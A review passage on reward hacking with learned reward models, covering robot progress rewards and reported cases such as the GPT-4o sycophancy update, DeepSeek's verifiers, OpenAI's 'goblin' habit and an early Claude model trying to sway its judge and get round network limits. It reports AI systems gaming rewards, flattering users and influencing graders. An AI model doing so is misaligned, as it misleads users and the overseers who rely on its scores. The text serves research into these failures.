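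Suppose a robot can rest a peg on the rim of its socket every time, and that this produces a progress reading of 0.96, which the learned test counts as success. A real insertion works only half the time. From a state with a reading of 0.9, resting the peg on the rim has a base return of 1, and attempting a real insertion has a base return of 0.5. Shaping subtracts 0.9 from both, leaving 0.10 and −0.40, so resting the peg on the rim is the best policy with or without shaping. The invariance proof is correct, but the policy it preserves here is the best one for triggering the learned test.

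The threshold also gives a false success the same reward as a real one. Under the plain difference, an estimate that wrongly rose from 0.90 to 0.96 would earn 0.06, while a real insertion would earn 0.10. Ghasemipour and colleagues' success test ends the attempt without adding a bonus, so a false success there earns only the fall in predicted steps.

Tan and colleagues tested their model on 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a table. It correctly classified 92.8% of them as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. But this test counted an attempt as successful only if its final progress estimate was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. The reward requires only a single estimate of 0.95, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for that rule. A policy trained on this reward may also find errors in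 the model that are rare in recordings.

An optional safeguard compares the estimate based on the start image with the one based on the goal image, because the two tend to disagree in unfamiliar states. The system gives an update the weight

exp(−α × (difference / average)²)

With the paper's simulation setting of α = 20, estimates of 0.90 and 0.86 give a weight of 0.96, while 0.90 and 0.50 give about 0.001. The weighting blocks most updates on which the two estimates disagree, but it doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way, as can happen when a peg on the rim looks inserted from every camera.

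The paper's proof also assumes that the task never ends, and the paper doesn't mention that real attempts need a final potential of zero.

### Three repairs from 2026

One response is to reward the robot only for progress that the system is confident about. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best match as the progress estimate. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and further along the demonstration than any earlier confident match, and 0 otherwise. The system sets the required match strength by comparing the demonstration with itself.

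This rule removes the trap in the worked case by making an attempt more rewarding than waiting. A failed attempt loses no reward, because recorded progress never falls, and a successful one gains some. Going back and forth gains none. However, the rule doesn't penalize a robot for dropping an object, and it still rewards a confident but mistaken match.

Yang and colleagues illustrated the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received 0.50 times as much reward as the successful one, but about 1.89 times as much without the confidence requirement. When they applied the same rule for new maxima to Robo-Dopamine's estimates, the ratio was 0.84. A single pair of attempts can't show how typical these ratios are, but the group also trained real robots. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test attempts, before practice and after 90 practice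 attempts with each reward.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object over | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Detailed feedback helped most with folding, where complete successes were too rare to learn from. In the hand-over task, the reward model Robometer did worse than a simple success signal, so an unreliable progress measure can be worse than none. The researchers note that RARM may miss small changes in contact or grip, and that it misestimates progress in tasks with repeated movements because the same scene appears at several stages.

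A second response scores the movement instead of the state. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict how a compressed description of the camera image should change over the next half second. They then compare the predicted change with the actual one. The score is

direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Here "direction" is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways, and "size" is the smaller change divided by the larger. A movement in the right direction but half the expected size scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A robot that doesn't move scores about −0.3, so these raw scores penalize waiting.

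Unlike potential differences, these scores don't cancel over a loop. If we treat the movements as separate steps along a line, five perfect steps forward score 5, and one fast movement back over the same distance scores −0.2 − 0.24 = −0.44. In principle, a robot could repeat this loop for reward, as the simulated bicycle did by circling. Whether a real robot could do so depends on its speed limits and on how the researchers rescale the scores before training.

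The researchers tested the scores on 400 real attempts, 234 successful and 166 failed. A randomly chosen success had a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time with Dream2Reward and 93% with Robometer. But 200 of the successes were human demonstrations, while a trained policy produced every failure. A scorer that could only distinguish human-guided movement from the policy's, and guessed when both attempts came from the policy, would also reach 93%. Much of the result might therefore reflect who controlled the robot.

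The third response is to add failures, which demonstrations lack. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) caused failures in a simulator by turning off collision avoidance, shifting the target of a grasp, or twisting the arm while it carried an object. Their labels rise until the mistake and then fall, though in some attempts the robot recovers and progress resumes. The full dataset has 27,000 episodes. The group generated 12,000 of them this way, and some of those are successes.

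The resulting model's predictions differed from the labels by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the next best model. All the models did worse on videos from a real-robot dataset, where the new model's error was 0.259 and the others' ranged from 0.480 to 0.538. The comparison favours the new model because the labels follow the group's definition of progress, which the other models did not learn.

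Fang and colleagues kept the simulator's true success reward when training policies and added the predicted progress after every five actions, scaled so that the additions totaled at most 1 per episode. The resulting policies matched or outperformed those trained on the success reward alone.

The true success reward doesn't remove every incentive to wait. Suppose a robot's progress estimate reaches 0.9 near the start of an episode. Without discounting, waiting until the end earns almost 0.9 in progress rewards. An immediate attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 1 if it succeeds, assuming success ends the episode, and about 0.5 if it fails and the estimate drops to 0.5 and stays there. The attempt earns 0.75 on average, so waiting is better. Using the same estimate as a potential would remove this incentive.

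### Why frame order is a weak test

Developers often test a progress measure by shuffling a video's frames and checking whether the measure's scores recover the original order. A correlation of 1 between the recovered and original orders means a perfect ordering. Across seven datasets, Robo-Dopamine's larger model averaged 0.94 to 0.96 with several cameras, while an earlier model, VLAC, averaged 0.24 to 0.33.

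A measure can pass this test without detecting whether the task is going well. Suppose it scores only how close the gripper is to the target. In every successful video, the gripper carries the object steadily closer, so the scores put the frames in the right order. An empty gripper at the target also gets the top score, but no successful video shows this. A policy trained to maximize the measure will learn to move the gripper to the target empty, because that is easier than carrying the object.

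The robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that progress can't be distinguished from elapsed time in videos that advance steadily to success. It recommends tests with failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. On the 400 attempts from the Dream2Reward experiment, Robo-Dopamine scored a success above a failure only 41% of the time, worse than chance, despite its strong results on frame order.

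Part of this failure may come from averaging scores over an attempt. A successful attempt that rises steadily from 0 to 1 averages 0.5, while a failed one that quickly reaches 0.8 and stalls averages almost 0.8. A model could therefore score every frame correctly and still rank the failed attempt higher. The comparison does show which attempts training would favor if the reward at every step were the current progress level.

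Dream2Reward also reports this kind of training, on a simulated robot that had to close a microwave door. The policy was saved at regular intervals, and the 20% of versions with the highest learned scores were tested. These versions succeeded in 100% of attempts when Dream2Reward was the reward, and in 0.5% when Robo-Dopamine's progress level was the reward.

The researchers tested only part of Robo-Dopamine's method, using a single camera and leaving out both the completion reward and potential-based shaping. Using the progress level as the reward at each step is close to the objective that Tan and colleagues had warned against. The result therefore supports their warning about how to use the measure, although errors in the measure itself may also have contributed.

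## Reports from large training runs and a released chatbot

Companies that train large language models sometimes publish accounts of rewards that went wrong. These accounts cover real users and training runs far larger than most academic experiments, but the companies choose what to disclose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this behaviour, called *sycophancy*, partly as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers, which makes it a form of reward hacking.

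OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users had rated only past answers, so OpenAI needed some way to score new ones during training, and a learned reward model is the most likely one.

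The company's offline tests generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive user results.

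Those user trials were a weak check on the new reward because their metrics, like the reward, included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model scores higher in both training and the trial. Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments have the same weakness when the gold model and the proxy share an error.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

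OpenAI established what it had changed, what its tests had shown, and that the earlier version gave more balanced answers, but not which change caused the problem. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, three days later, was more cautious. Its early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have contributed in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports training a version without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this explanation.

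A made-up example shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs signal is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training starts to favour flattery once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the main reward still scores honesty higher by the same margin as before.

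The thumbs signal could predict perfectly what users will approve. The problem would then be the choice of target, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. The good results from the user trial suggest that the choice of target was at least part of the problem. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committing to block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

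### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of most of its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems. It was rewarded for correct solutions, which programs checked by comparing its final answers with known ones or running its code on test cases, and for following the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

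The researchers avoided learned reward models for these problems, both for final answers and for individual steps, because they had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

They had two further objections to process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The researchers still found these models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but the benefits in large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation.

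Guo and colleagues also write that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They cite Gao and colleagues, who studied scores for whole answers, and they give no measurements from their own attempts with step scores. Cheng and colleagues later trained policies on step scores alone and matched the accuracy of training on final answers. Guo and colleagues caution that their failed attempts don't prove that the approach can't work. R1-Zero shows that a policy can learn a great deal without a learned reward when a program can check the answers, but there was no comparison run to show how a learned reward would have done.

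The researchers considered a language model robust as a judge when it compares an answer with a known correct one. Zhao and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule, because many of their judges accepted empty replies even when given the correct answer.

### A small dose of preference reward

No program can check whether general advice is helpful, so the final R1 model needed a learned reward for questions that ask for it. Guo and colleagues trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. To discourage the reward model from favouring long answers, they kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit the reward model.

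Their evidence is a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They noticed the decline because they tracked Codeforces performance separately from the reward. But the helpfulness reward was not meant to measure programming skill, so the answers may have become more helpful even as the model got worse at programming. People could have compared answers from the start and end of the run to settle this.

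With the shorter schedule, and with programs still checking the reasoning problems, the final stage improved both kinds of performance. The model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. A language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval, and a language model had also chosen between the answers used to train the reward, so the two may share biases. Votes by people are better evidence, and a week after its release R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models.

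### A learned verifier for proofs

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, therefore used a learned verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier lists any errors and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. It learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored on the same scale.

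A verifier trained only to match these scores could give a flawed proof the right score and invent errors to justify it. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. When they made its judgement part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so some of the rise could have come from the verifier learning to exploit it.

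The proof writer also has to assess its own proof. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × agreement × quality of the self-assessment

where agreement is 1 minus the difference between the writer's score for its own proof and the verifier's. The table assumes that the self-assessment gets the highest quality rating.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
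|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the error | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the error | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the error | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The writer gains by admitting an error only if the verifier also finds it, and otherwise loses by admitting it. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on how reliably the verifier finds errors.

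Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier in each round on new proofs from the improving writer. To label a proof automatically, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine error, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

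Repeated checks work well against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each of 64 independent checks has a 10% chance of finding an error, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of error, all 64 checks miss it, the flawed proof is labelled correct, and retraining on that label reinforces the verifier's tendency to accept such errors.

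Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs from three competitions, and their grades are the best evidence that the writer had not simply learned to fool the verifier. The system had searched through many candidate proofs for each problem, checking each proof up to 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results cover only the best proofs for 24 problems, including six from a Chinese olympiad, so they don't establish the verifier's overall false positive rate.

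Some of the paper's other results are less independent. On the researchers' own set of 91 problems, the system outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the graders were copies of the final verifier. Unlike the other two models, the system had trained against earlier versions of that verifier.

DeepSeek's later work shows that a learned reward can support strong results in large-scale training. The earlier objection about the resources required still applies, since the project needed expert labels, a second model to check the first, and repeated retraining. The researchers did not publish a run with a fixed verifier, so it is unknown how much the retraining contributed.

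### The goblins and other cases from 2026

A reward can also distort a model's style in ways that ordinary tests don't measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several versions of its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit had not shown up as a drop in any test score. The company first checked for it because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across such mentions suggested counting them.

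The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say outright that this reward was a learned model, but a simple rule could hardly judge whether an answer is playful and nerdy.

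The comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answer and scoring it again would separate the two explanations. In either case, the habit of mentioning goblins could spread, because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the parts that didn't raise the score.

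Training rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Removing a faulty reward therefore may not undo what a model has learned from it, or prevent later models from learning the same habit from that model's answers.

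Researchers can sometimes catch exploitation during training by comparing several measures. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a language model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. At first, the reward was the share of the human critiques that the model also made, so a model that listed 20 faults, including the two that people found, would get the maximum reward. The model learned to write far too many critiques.

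The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant critiques, combined with a learned reward model. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers responded by changing the instructions for the language model that compared the critiques, telling it to check for repetition first.

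A model can also try to influence a learned judge directly. Automated monitoring of internal use at Anthropic found fewer than ten cases in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, tried to sway a language model that was judging its work.

### Why these reports don't give a rate

The published cases can't be used to estimate how often policies exploit learned rewards. Companies have little reason to report rewards that worked as intended, and they can't report exploitation they never noticed. A reward that made answers slightly too confident would be harder to notice and measure than one that encouraged a rare, memorable word like "goblin", and users might even approve of the added confidence.

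Figures for other kinds of reward hacking can't replace the missing data on how often policies fool learned graders. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against combining the exploitation of learned rewards with the exploitation of test suites or the software environment. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes, but that figure concerns weaknesses in the training environment rather than in a learned grader.

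Avoiding learned rewards doesn't prevent exploitation either. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of reward hacking in tool use, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which had trained only on rewards from programs and rules, did so in 13.9%. The two share a base model, but their later training differed in more than one way, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that pre-release tests still can't reliably identify the most worrying behaviour. This is a developer's judgement about reinforcement learning in general. To turn such judgements into rates, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports state the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and how evaluators decided what counted as an exploit. Reports should also state whether the behaviour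 persists after developers close the loophole.
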